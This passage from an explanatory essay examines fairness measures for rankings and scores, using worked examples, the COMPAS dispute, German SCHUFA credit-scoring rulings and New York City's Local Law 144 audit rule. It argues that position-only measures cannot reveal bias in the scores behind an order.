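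Pairwise parity lacks the third property because it has no position weights, and it has the next two for the same reason. When all the women are ranked last, pairwise parity is −1 however long the list is, but the difference in average exposure depends on the length. With equal numbers of men and women, that difference is 0.32 in a list of six and about 0.10 in a list of 100. A company judged by average exposure could therefore appear to treat women more fairly simply because more people had applied.

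Group size has a similar effect. If the only woman in a list of six comes last, her exposure is 0.60 times the men's average. If she comes first, it is 2.17 times the average. On the pairwise scale, the two cases score −1 and 1. Schumacher and colleagues found that most measures give nearly fair values when a very small minority fills the bottom places, and they advise caution where that minority already faces discrimination. None of the 11 measures both gives more weight to the top of the list and allows comparisons between lists of different lengths.

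The last row of the table confirms the problem with adding 1 to every score in the wide list. Schumacher and colleagues added constants to the relevance scores of Wikipedia articles in five searches, and in two of them this turned an apparent advantage for the protected group into a disadvantage. Multiplying all the scores by the same number is less harmful and changes only the difference version of disparate treatment.

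### Same direction, different degree

Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, are more reassuring about whether the measures agree. They consider many rankings from the same source and assume that any bias is steady, meaning that the protected group's chance of holding a place only rises or only falls down the list. Under this assumption, they prove that rND, rKL, rRD, the difference in average exposure and pairwise parity all reach their best value at the same point. They also prove that all but pairwise parity improve or worsen together as the bias changes, and pairwise parity followed the same pattern in their simulations.

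The measures still differed in how much unfairness they showed. When the protected group made up 20% of a list and was at a complete disadvantage, rND, rKL and exposure gave values of around 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the worst, while pairwise parity gave 1. Kuhlman and colleagues therefore consider any of these four suitable for a system that will remove the bias, but recommend pairwise parity for measuring it, especially when the protected group is small.

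The assumption of steady bias fails for the order man, woman, woman, woman, man, man, where exposure and pairwise parity disagree about which group is ahead. To see how often it might hold in practice, Kuhlman and colleagues looked at 15 weeks of rankings in which about 90 experts each week picked the ten best quarterbacks in American football. They used the league's two conferences as the groups, and the rankings were consistent with a steady trend in ten of the 15 weeks. This is weak support, because the test fits the best trend to the data and then checks only for evidence against that trend in the same data.

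Evidence from other real rankings is less encouraging. Raj and Ekstrand compared the measures on several datasets in 2022 and, according to Schumacher and colleagues, found no clear consensus among them. They also tested how much parameters and list length affect the results. Even on lists of six, such choices can change the conclusion. In the table below, both versions of rND divide by the worst case, the exposure-based measures use logarithmic weights, and the two significance tests use the 10% level without correction for repeated testing.

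| Measure | Fair value | Close list | Alternating list |
|---|---|---|---|
| rND, cut-offs at 2, 4 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rND, cut-off at every position | 0 | 1 | 0.51 |
| FA\*IR test, 50% target | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hypergeometric test | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Average exposure, men to women | 1 | 1.82 | 1.33 |
| AWRF, 50% target | 1 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Disparate treatment ratio | 1 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
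| Disparate impact ratio | 1 | 1.82 | 1.37 |
| Pairs the women win | Half | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Fair Bubble Sort's measure | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Rank equality errors, scores taken as true | Equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Every measure that scores the two lists differently rates the alternating one as fairer. But the measures disagree about how fair it is. It is perfectly fair by rND with three cut-offs, yet women win only a third of their pairs. The close list gets the worst possible score on both versions of rND, but it passes the FA\*IR test and scores nearly perfectly on AWRF. The wide list would have the same entries as the close list in every row except the treatment and impact ratios.

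## What an order reveals about the scores behind it

The close list and the wide list get the same result from every position-only measure, although the men's average score is 0.03 above the women's in one and 0.79 above it in the other. Better cut-offs or position weights wouldn't help. The reason is a short argument with three premises:

1. A position-only measure depends on the order and the group labels alone.
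2. Many different sets of scores produce the same order.
3. Organisations use scores for more than putting people in order.

So a good result on a position-only measure can't certify those other uses.

### Same order, different scores

Premise 1 is true by definition. Zehlike and colleagues note that exposure may still depend on the scores indirectly, since the system may have used them to build the ranking. But the scores can affect the measure only by changing the order.

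Premise 2 takes a few lines to prove. Write s for the scores, g for the group labels and r(s) for the order that sorting produces. A position-only measure then has the form

M = F(r(s), g)

Applying a strictly increasing function φ to every score leaves the order unchanged. If sᵢ > sⱼ, then φ(sᵢ) > φ(sⱼ), so r(φ(s)) = r(s) and M keeps its value. No formula can recover the gap between the groups' average scores from M, because the close list and the wide list have the same M but gaps of 0.03 and 0.79. Combining several position-only measures doesn't help, because they are all computed from the same order.

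The order does set some limits. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, it restricts the men's average minus the women's as follows:

| Order | Possible gap between the averages |
|---|---|
| Man, man, man, woman, woman, woman | 0 to 1 |
| Man, woman, man, woman, man, woman | 0 to 0.33 |
| Man, woman, woman, woman, man, man | −0.67 to 0.33 |

The last of these orders comes as close to equal average exposure as a fixed list of six can, but it doesn't show which group has the higher average score. The men average 0.12 more than the women if the scores are 0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.46, but the women average 0.48 more if the scores are 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.20 and 0.10.

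Singh and Joachims observe that their parity constraint produces the same ranking from the close list and the wide list because it is "ignorant of relevance". They worried about the employer, who would find a poor candidate in roughly every second place. Applicants have reason to worry too, because a model could rate the women much too low without changing the ranking. Merit-based measures distinguish the two lists, but they don't check whether the scores are accurate.

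### A cut-off at 0.60

Suppose an employer scores the six people in the alternating list and interviews everyone with at least 0.60. A second model gives the same scores but subtracts 0.05 from each woman's.

| Applicant | Original score | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Woman | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Man | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Woman | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Man | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Woman | 0.40 | 0.35 |
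| Men who reach 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Women who reach 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The penalty doesn't change the order, so the women still have 0.75 times the men's average exposure and still rank higher in three of the nine pairs. But men and women originally had the same chance of an interview, and with the penalty the women's chance is half the men's, well below the 80% threshold in the four-fifths rule.

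Any penalty below 0.10 on the women's scores would not change this order, because each woman but the last initially scores 0.10 higher than the next man. If a group is already at the bottom, the penalty can be as large as the scale allows without changing the order. The wide list is the close list with 0.76 subtracted from every woman's score.

An auditor can't always solve this by checking the cut-off directly, because there may not be one yet. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose appetite for risk varies, so the people who design its score don't know which cut-off it will use. According to *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020), many internet companies choose their cut-offs through experiments on live users after building the score. In other cases,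 one organisation develops a score to support decisions made by others, as with COMPAS, an example cited in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2024).

### Prices, pooled lists and second systems

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) points out that lenders use predictions of default to set interest rates as well as to accept or reject applicants. It cites work by Fuster and colleagues, who put machine-learned credit scores into an economic model of loan pricing. The results suggested economic harm to Black and Hispanic borrowers.

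The penalty of 0.05 would visibly change the interest rate a lender needs to break even. Suppose the scores are probabilities of repayment and a borrower who defaults pays nothing back. Ignoring other costs, the break-even rate is 1/p − 1, where p is the score. For the woman in second place, the penalty raises that rate from 25% to 33%. She remains second, and the men's rates don't change.

Employers may also compare people from separate lists. If the runner-up for another vacancy is a man with a score of 0.78, and the employer considers both runners-up for a third job, the woman with 0.80 ranks ahead of him without the penalty but behind him with it. An audit of either original list would find the same result with or without the penalty.

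Scores often go into other software too. Nandy and colleagues at LinkedIn mention that later machine-learning systems may use a score before anyone sees a final recommendation. Suppose a second system adds a test result to each applicant's first score. The woman in fourth place gets 0.60 on the test and the man in fifth place gets 0.68. Without the penalty, her total is 1.20 and his is 1.18. With the penalty, her total drops to 1.15 and he moves ahead of her, even though the penalty didn't change the first ranking.

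Some readers see the scores as well as the order. An employer who sees 0.80 for the third applicant and 0.79 for the fourth will probably treat them alike. If the fourth applicant's score is 0.03, the employer may well stop after the third.

Kallus and Zhou describe cities that use risk predictions to decide what to inspect or repair first. If inspectors start with the riskiest building and continue until the money runs out, only the order of the scores matters. Kallus and Zhou also describe hospitals and probation services that use a risk score to decide how much help someone gets, and in those cases the size of the score matters too.

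### When a score counts as a decision

A dispute over credit scores in Germany shows how much can depend on a score even when nobody uses it to make a list. SCHUFA, a private credit bureau, estimates how likely people are to meet their payments by comparing them with people who had similar characteristics in the past, and supplies these probabilities to banks and other businesses. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, says that businesses use them to decide on contracts, such as loans and purchases on invoice, and their terms.

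A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

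The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first chance to interpret the article. Three conditions have to hold:

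- there is a decision;
- it rests solely on automated processing;
- it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The Court held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a credit score. SCHUFA's scoring was clearly automated. For the third condition, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Producing a score is therefore itself a decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

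The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score. The bank would have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. Under the Court's reading, the GDPR prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards, which must include measures to prevent discriminatory effects.

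The judgment doesn't address whether SCHUFA's scores are fair, and it doesn't make every score a decision. German courts have since disagreed about how much proof a person needs. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) presumes that a business that pays for a score relies heavily on it, unless someone shows otherwise. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), an order from an appeal court, holds more narrowly that producing a score or passing it on is not enough.

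On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about how much SCHUFA has to explain. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA formally won all four appeals, and a court in Dresden must now examine each score separately. But if a score decided whether someone got a contract, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings. It can't refuse just by calling the method a trade secret. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) adds that a contract refusal soon after SCHUFA sent the score can be enough evidence that the score decided the matter.

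In one of these cases, the probabilities that SCHUFA had sent to the same bank about the same man ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and its letter to him didn't explain the difference. A measure based only on position can't be applied here, because the man wasn't ranked in any list. The bank received a number for him and could compare it with any minimum it chose.

### What a complete ranking can prove

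The argument so far has relied on short lists with convenient gaps between the scores, but an order can reveal much more in a large pool. If scores are continuous, so that there are no ties, and men and women are spread the same way over all positions, their scores must have the same distribution.

"The same spread" means that the top 1% of the list contains the same share of all the women as of all the men, and so does the top 2%, and so on to the bottom. The proof is short:

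1. Choose any score t, and let p be the share of the pool that scores above t.
2. Sorting puts exactly these people in the top p of the list.
3. The spread is the same, so the top p contains equal shares of the women and the men.
4. Equal shares of the women and the men therefore score above t.

This holds for every t, so the two distributions are identical. Vogel and colleagues express the same condition with a curve that plots the share of one group above each score against the share of the other. The distributions match if and only if the curve is a straight diagonal. Vogel and colleagues apply this condition separately to people with good and bad outcomes, such as borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. For qualified people, Nandy and colleagues use the reverse implication, that equal score distributions lead to equal rank distributions.

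This is a serious objection to a sweeping version of the argument. If men's and women's scores have identical distributions, any common cut-off passes the same share of each group, and any pricing formula that uses only the score charges both groups the same range of prices. The penalty of 0.05 would also show up in the ranking of such a pool. If equal numbers of men and women have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, taking 0.05 off every woman's score reduces women's share of the top 10% from 50% to 37.5%.

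Even with six people, the full order limits how much the groups' pass rates can differ at a common cut-off. The largest possible difference equals the largest gap between the share of all the men and the share of all the women who appear in any top k. For the alternating list, this is one third. The original scores already produce that difference at a cut-off of 0.85, which passes one man and no women. With the penalty, the same difference also appears at 0.60, the employer's cut-off. The order alone therefore doesn't determine the difference at a particular cut-off.

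### Where the proof stops working

The proof requires an equal spread at every point in the list, but most position-only measures only summarize the spread. For example, suppose eight applicants are ranked in the order man, woman, woman, woman, woman, man, man, man. With logarithmic weights, the women's average exposure is 0.97 times the men's, which is almost parity. But a cut-off just below the fifth applicant passes all four women and only one of the four men.

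Vogel and colleagues give a similar example for credit. Creditworthy people in both groups have the same chance of ranking above someone who would default, so a summary of the order looks fair. But at a cut-off of 0.85, the bank rejects 30% of the creditworthy people in one group and 60% in the other. These rates are equal only at a cut-off of 0.72, where the bank rejects 20% of the creditworthy people in each group but approves about a quarter of the people who would default.

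A list that stops early can also hide unequal treatment further down the ranking. Suppose half of a pool of 1,000 people are women, and the top 100 are evenly mixed. All the remaining men come next, followed by all the remaining women. Anyone who sees only the top 100 will find equal treatment, but a lender that accepts the top 500 will accept 90% of the men and 10% of the women.

Separate pools cause a different problem, because the proof covers only a pool that the software sorted together. For example, one city might have 80 men and 20 women with scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, while another has 20 men and 80 women with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Each city's list can pass a test of equal spread, but a national cut-off of 0.5 would accept 80% of the men and 20% of the women.

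Re-ranking invalidates the second step of the proof because the people at the top are no longer exactly those with the highest scores. The coin toss that gives men and women equal average exposure in the close list also does so in the wide list, but it leaves the average score gap of 0.79 unchanged. The equal exposure therefore gives the kind of misleading impression that Ferrara and colleagues warned about. If a bank or another program later uses the original scores, the re-ranking has no effect there.

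Nandy and colleagues avoid that problem by changing the scores instead of the positions, so the order and the scores still match. They replace each person's score with the share of qualified members of that person's group who score no higher. They can then map the results back to the original scale, because other systems may depend on it. A developer who worries about losing accuracy can mix the adjusted scores with the old ones.

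Even a complete, unaltered ranking doesn't show how many points separate two scores. The close list and the wide list both rank all the men above all the women, but a lender who sets prices by score would charge very different rates in the two cases.

Scores can have the same distribution in two groups and still be inaccurate for one of them. Suppose half the men and half the women in a large pool can do a job well. The model gives every capable man a score above 0.5 and every other man a score below it. For the women, it draws scores at random from the same distribution. A cut-off of 0.5 then accepts half of each group, and the two groups are spread over the list in the same way. But the cut-off accepts all the capable men and only half of the capable women. An auditor needs to know how people actually performed to notice this.

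### Does the size of a score mean anything?

Another objection to the argument is that the difference between 0.03 and 0.79 was never meaningful. Becker and colleagues, who all worked at SCHUFA, point out that a company could hide bias by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups differ little and shrinking the parts where they differ a lot. Everyone would keep the same place and the score would be just as accurate, but a measure based on score gaps would show less bias.

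A strictly increasing function can turn the wide list into the close list by leaving scores of 0.80 and above alone and raising 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 to 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. The gap between the averages shrinks from 0.79 to 0.03, but no woman moves up in the ranking. A measure that ignores the scale doesn't change, and on that view its inability to tell the two lists apart is a strength. Schumacher and colleagues likewise include insensitivity to shifting and stretching the scores among the properties they would like a measure to have.

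The disagreement is about what kind of scale the scores use. *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (2020) sets out Stevens's standard 1946 distinction. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning, so applying any strictly increasing function to the scores gives equally good ones. On an interval scale, the distances also have meaning, and only linear changes, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserve that meaning.

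Researchers who measure poverty have the same problem. *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data* (2026) objects to using ordinal data to calculate how far people fall below a poverty line, because subtracting or dividing ordinal values is meaningless. Counting how many people fall below the line is still legitimate. Likewise, counting the women who reach the 0.60 cut-off doesn't require meaningful distances between scores, as long as everyone knows the cut-off.

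No one can tell from the six scores alone whether someone penalised the women or changed the scale for everyone. A strictly increasing function can turn the alternating list's original scores into the penalised ones, just as one can turn the wide list's scores into the close list's. If the employer lowers the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.55 at the same time, the same people get interviews as before, so the harm comes from keeping the old cut-off.

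So whether the scale matters depends on what people do with the score:

| Use of the score | Does a change of scale affect people? |
|---|---|
| Software sorts by it and then discards it | No |
| A bank accepts the best 40% of applicants | No |
| A bank adjusts its cut-off to match the new scale | No |
| A bank keeps a fixed cut-off | Yes |
| A fixed formula turns the score into a price | Yes |
| Another system adds the score to a test result | Yes |
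| A reader takes the score as a probability | Yes |

Becker and colleagues defend their position with the example of logistic regression, a common statistical method whose output a company can report as a probability or as log-odds. Both versions contain the same assessment of risk, and Becker and colleagues think people who use the score would probably adapt to whichever version they get. That is reasonable for a bank that knows the reporting has changed, but less convincing for an employer who bought the software years ago and still rejects everyone who scores below 60.

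Their preferred measure is "purely ranking-based", so it too gives the close list and the wide list the same value. This fits poorly with one of their reasons for studying scores, which is that a score may only affect what someone pays and never lead to a yes or no. They also define a version that keeps the original scale, which would suit a lender with a fixed pricing formula better.

The case for taking the scale seriously is strongest when scores are probabilities of relevance, as Singh and Joachims's are. A company can't stretch that scale without making the numbers false. If it published the close list in place of the wide list, records of what employers did could show that the women's figures were false. A language model's rating from 0 to 100 usually isn't meant as a probability. The gap between 60 and 65 doesn't matter if software uses the rating only to sort people, but it matters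 a great deal to someone rated 60 if the employer requires at least 65.

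## Measures of fairness for the scores themselves

An auditor who has the scores can compare them directly instead of guessing at them from the order. Score-level measures do this, either with the scores alone or with a record of how people later turned out. Most of them test one of three conditions:

- Independence: men and women have the same distribution of scores, so any cut-off passes the same share of each group.
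- Separation: men and women with the same true outcome have the same distribution of scores. Capable men and capable women pass any cut-off equally often, and so do men and women who can't do the job.
- Calibration, or sufficiency: a given score means the same thing in both groups. If 70% of the men with a score of 0.7 can do the job, so can 70% of the women with that score.

### Why the conditions conflict

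Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women can do a job. Among both men and women, a model gives a high score to 80% of those who can do the job and 20% of those who can't.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 56 | 44 |
| Capable people among them | 48 (86%) | 32 (73%) |

Separation holds, but independence fails because more men than women get a high score. Calibration fails too, because a high score is better evidence of ability in a man than in a woman.

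A better model can't avoid the conflict between independence, calibration and separation as long as the groups differ in ability and the score is imperfect. If independence and calibration both held, the two groups would have the same spread of scores and the same success rate at each score, so their overall success rates would be the same, which they are not. Separation rules out calibration because, by Bayes' rule, the odds that a high scorer is capable equal the group's overall odds times a factor, which is how many times more often capable people get high scores than others do. Separation makes that factor the same for both groups, here 4, but the overall odds are 1.5 for men and 0.67 for women, so high-scoring men are more likely to be capable than high-scoring women. Independence and separation can hold together only if capable people score no better than anyone else, which makes the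 score useless.

A perfect score would satisfy separation and calibration but still violate independence. Becker and colleagues therefore think independence is usually not an intuitive standard of fairness. They also warn that calibration alone doesn't prevent discrimination. In the example, a model could score the men individually and give every woman 0.4. The women's scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 40% of them are capable, but an employer with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject them all.

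Separation and calibration also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate. If managers underrate capable women, a model that reproduces the managers' ratings exactly will satisfy both conditions.

### The gap at every cut-off

To measure how far a score is from independence, Becker and colleagues take the difference between the two groups' pass rates at each cut-off and average its size over all cut-offs:

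raw gap = (1/L) × ∫ | share of men above t − share of women above t | dt

Here t is the cut-off, and L is the length of the scale. The table shows the calculation for the close list.

| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Gap in pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.77 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.77 to 0.78 | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 0.78 to 0.79 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.79 to 0.80 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.80 to 0.81 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
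| 0.81 to 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Above 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 3, and each covers 0.01 of the scale from 0 to 1, so the raw gap is 0.03. The wide list has a gap of 1 at every cut-off from 0.03 to 0.80, which brings its raw gap to 0.79.

Becker and colleagues prove that this average is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in scores that turns one group's distribution into the other's. In the close list, lowering each man's score by 0.03 makes the men's scores identical to the women's. The distance is never smaller than the difference between the groups' average scores, and it equals that difference when one group is ahead at every cut-off, as in both lists.

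The result depends on how an auditor defines the length of the scale. If the auditor uses the range from the lowest to the highest score in the list, the close list's gap rises from 0.03 to 0.6, because its six scores span only 0.05.

The version that Becker and colleagues prefer avoids this problem. It sets the cut-off by picking a person from the list at random and passing everyone who ranks above them. The average gap in pass rates is then 0.5 for both the close list and the wide list, the highest possible value for two groups of equal size. Standardising by rank makes results comparable across models with different scales.

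The choice can affect conclusions about real data. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, then compared the pass rates of men and women with the same outcome.

| | Raw gap | Gap by rank |
|---|---|---|
| Among high earners | 0.161 | 0.107 |
| Among everyone else | 0.118 | 0.164 |

Women were at a disadvantage in all four comparisons. The gap was larger among high earners by the raw version and among everyone else by the rank version. Most people in the data had low scores, so a cut-off drawn from the list usually falls low on the scale.

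An average of absolute gaps doesn't show which group is disadvantaged, so Becker and colleagues also report how much of the gap disadvantages each group. In a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, a model that used sex as an input had a gap of 0.083 among good borrowers, 99% of it to the disadvantage of women. Without that input the gap was 0.048, and 93% of it favoured women, although a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in so small a sample.

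### Accurate within each group, wrong between them

A common test of a score's fairness is whether it is equally accurate for each group. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen capable person scores higher than a randomly chosen person who isn't capable. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Consider four applicants:

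| | Capable | Not capable |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Woman | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The AUC is 1 both among the men and among the women. But the capable woman scores below the man who can't do the job, so an employer with two vacancies would hire both men. Subtracting the same amount from every woman's score doesn't change the order among the women, so such a penalty never affects their AUC.

Kallus and Zhou designed xAUC to detect this by taking the two people in each comparison from different groups:

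xAUC(women, men) = probability that a capable woman scores higher than a man who isn't capable

xAUC(men, women) is the same with the sexes swapped. In the example, xAUC(women, men) is 0 and xAUC(men, women) is 1. Adding 0.35 to both women's scores would bring both values to 1.

An auditor calculates xAUC from people's true outcomes and the order of their scores, so stretching or shrinking the whole scale doesn't change it. A difference between the two xAUC values doesn't prove that a score is wrong, because an imperfect score that is calibrated for both groups will usually produce such a difference if the groups' success rates differ.

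### Five results for COMPAS

Kallus and Zhou present xAUC as a way to reconcile the two sides of a long dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica found that the tool's errors fell more heavily on black defendants. Its developer, then called Northpointe, replied that the tool was about equally accurate within each racial group. Both claims can be true at once, as the example of the four applicants shows.

Becker and colleagues applied their measures to the COMPAS scores in a file of 7,214 records, comparing black and white defendants. They reversed the scale so that a high score is good for the defendant, and standardised the gaps in the first three rows by rank.

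| Comparison of black and white defendants | Gap | Chance of a gap this large without a true difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates of people who did not reoffend (separation) | 0.161 | Below 1% |
| Pass rates of people who reoffended (separation) | 0.154 | Below 1% |
| Meaning of a given score (calibration) | 0.034 | 30% |
| ROC curves within each group | 0.016 | 31% |
| ROC curves across groups | 0.273 | Below 1% |

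Among defendants who did not reoffend, the pass rate at a cut-off drawn at random from the list was on average 16 percentage points lower for black defendants than for white defendants. The rND value of 0.44 for COMPAS could show only that the two groups held different positions in the list, because rND does not account for whether defendants reoffended.

For every cut-off, an ROC curve plots the share of people with good outcomes who pass against the share of people with bad outcomes who pass. The curves drawn separately for black and white defendants were almost the same, but the curves that pair one group's good outcomes with the other's bad outcomes were far apart, entirely to the disadvantage of black defendants.

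We would expect an imperfect but roughly calibrated score to have low calibration gaps and high separation gaps if recorded reoffending differs between the groups. The figures don't show which condition a court should care about. The calibration result is weaker evidence than it looks, because calibration gaps are hard to estimate. In the German credit data, gaps of almost 0.3 were not statistically significant.

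As SCHUFA employees, Becker and her co-authors have a stake in how others judge scores, but they have published their code, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

Kallus and Zhou found much the same pattern when they trained their own model on COMPAS data instead of using the tool's scores. Its AUC was 0.737 for black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, so by that measure it was slightly more accurate for black defendants. But when a black defendant who did not reoffend was compared with a white defendant who reoffended violently, the black defendant got the better score only 60.4% of the time. With the races swapped, the figure was 81.3%. A second algorithm, built for ranking, gave 59.9% and 82.7%.

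Kallus and Zhou then compared each group's members with people of both races. A non-reoffender scored better than a black reoffender 76.6% of the time, but better than a white reoffender only 64.1% of the time. The gap between non-reoffenders was smaller: black non-reoffenders scored better than reoffenders of both races 69.8% of the time, and white non-reoffenders 78.1%. They conclude that much of the disparity came from giving white reoffenders the benefit of the doubt.

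### Pairs with nearly the same score

None of these measures uses position weights, so they don't show whether errors in the scores cost anyone attention. At Meta, Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023), in *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, connect the two by looking only at close calls. They find pairs of people from different groups who appear in the same search and have almost the same score, with the woman slightly behind. They then compare outcomes:

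matched pair calibration = average of (woman's outcome − man's outcome) over all such pairs

If the scores treat both groups alike, the women should do about as well as the men ranked just above them. If the women do clearly better, the model has underrated them and they should have ranked higher. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1957 that discrimination costs the decision-maker money. If a bank holds women to a higher standard, the women who barely qualify for a loan will repay more often than the men who barely qualify.

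Adding a small bonus to every woman's score shows the link to exposure. A bonus of 0.02 can change the order only in pairs where the woman was less than 0.02 behind. If women in such pairs have the better outcomes, each swap moves the more valuable person to the position that gets more attention, and the whole ranking becomes more useful. Korevaar and colleagues prove this assuming that women do better in the matched pairs however closely the auditor matches them, and that the expected difference in outcomes depends only on the difference in scores.

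Comparing pairs only within the same search matters because errors can cancel out across searches. Suppose a model underrates women in searches for engineers and overrates them by the same amount in searches for nurses. Its scores may be calibrated on average, but if men and women have similar scores only in the engineering searches, women lose places there and gain none in the nursing searches.

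Korevaar and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with genres as the groups. They trained a simple model on the earliest 80% of the ratings and ranked the films in the remaining 20%.

| Scores for documentaries | Documentary's rating minus its match's, in stars |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.278 |
| Raised | 0.006 |
| Lowered | 0.507 |
| Calibrated | 0.066 |

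The original model scored documentaries too low, and raising their scores modestly removed almost all of the gap. Calibrating the scores for each genre left a gap of 0.066, even though the researchers had fitted the calibration to the same ratings they used for the test. This confirms that scores can be calibrated by group and still be wrong in close cases. Raising the scores made little difference to readers, since the quality of the ranking was 0.9590 out of 1 with the original scores and 0.9592 with the raised ones, a difference within the margin of error.

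When the ranked items are people and the outcome is a click, position can distort the comparison. Suppose the third man and the first woman in the close list are equally good, and 80% of employers who look at either would click. With logarithmic weights, 40% of employers click on him and 34% on her, only because she is one place lower. By this test, the model would appear to overrate her. Korevaar and colleagues suggest comparing neighbours in the list and including pairs in which the woman is ahead. Nandy and colleagues deal with the same problem at LinkedIn by estimating how quickly responses to an item fall as it moves down the page.

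The method also works only when some men and women have similar scores. In the wide list, the smallest difference between a man's score and a woman's is 0.77, so there are no pairs to match. The test therefore can't detect bias in a model that lowers a whole group's scores far enough.

### Training a credit score to close the gap

A Wasserstein distance can also serve as a training target. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, add it to the quantity that a credit model minimises:

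total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' scores

The model, findr, combines a logistic regression, whose coefficients a bank can read, with a neural network that picks up patterns the regression misses. The developer chooses λ, the weight on fairness. In the main tests, the gap is the raw Wasserstein distance between two groups' scores, calculated separately for people who defaulted and people who did not, then added together.

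Medina-Olivares and colleagues used eight public credit datasets, each with 1,000 to about 233,000 borrowers, and compared borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones. With λ at 0.1, findr's AUC changed by no more than 0.005 in seven of the eight. In the eighth, a set of vehicle loans, it fell from 0.641 to 0.611, and to 0.513 with λ at 1, which is hardly better than guessing. In data from Taiwan, a λ of 2 cut the gap from about 0.08 to almost zero, but AUC had already dropped from 0.774 to 0.665 with λ at 1.

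Narrowing the gap raises prediction error much more in some datasets than in others, and closing a small gap can still lead to a large increase. One dataset started with a gap of only about 0.025, yet forcing it towards zero caused one of the largest increases in error.

A gap of zero doesn't necessarily mean a model is useful, either. On the vehicle loans with λ at 0.1, a plain neural network had an AUC of exactly 0.500. A model that gives everyone the same score would have that AUC and no gap between any two groups, but it would be useless to a lender. Because the penalty applies to raw scores, a model can reduce it by squeezing its predictions closer together, without moving any young borrower up the list. The prediction error in the formula discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

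### New York City's median rule

New York City's legal measure for scores, Local Law 144, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the results are public. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States.

The calculation is in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. For a tool that scores people, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and then computes

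scoring rate of a group = share of its members who score above the median

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest scoring rate of any group

Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. In DCWP's example, a tool rates applicants for "culture fit". Of 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of 76 women, so the women's ratio is 0.82. The ratio for Asian women is 0.33, because 25% of them score above the median, compared with 75% of the group with the highest rate. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so that 25% is three people.

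The city's rule page, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, lists the rule as adopted and in effect from 5 July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" after an audit in December 2025, citing problems with complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

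The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. It covers tools that produce a ranking, but the rule provides calculations only for tools that score people, select them or sort them into categories.

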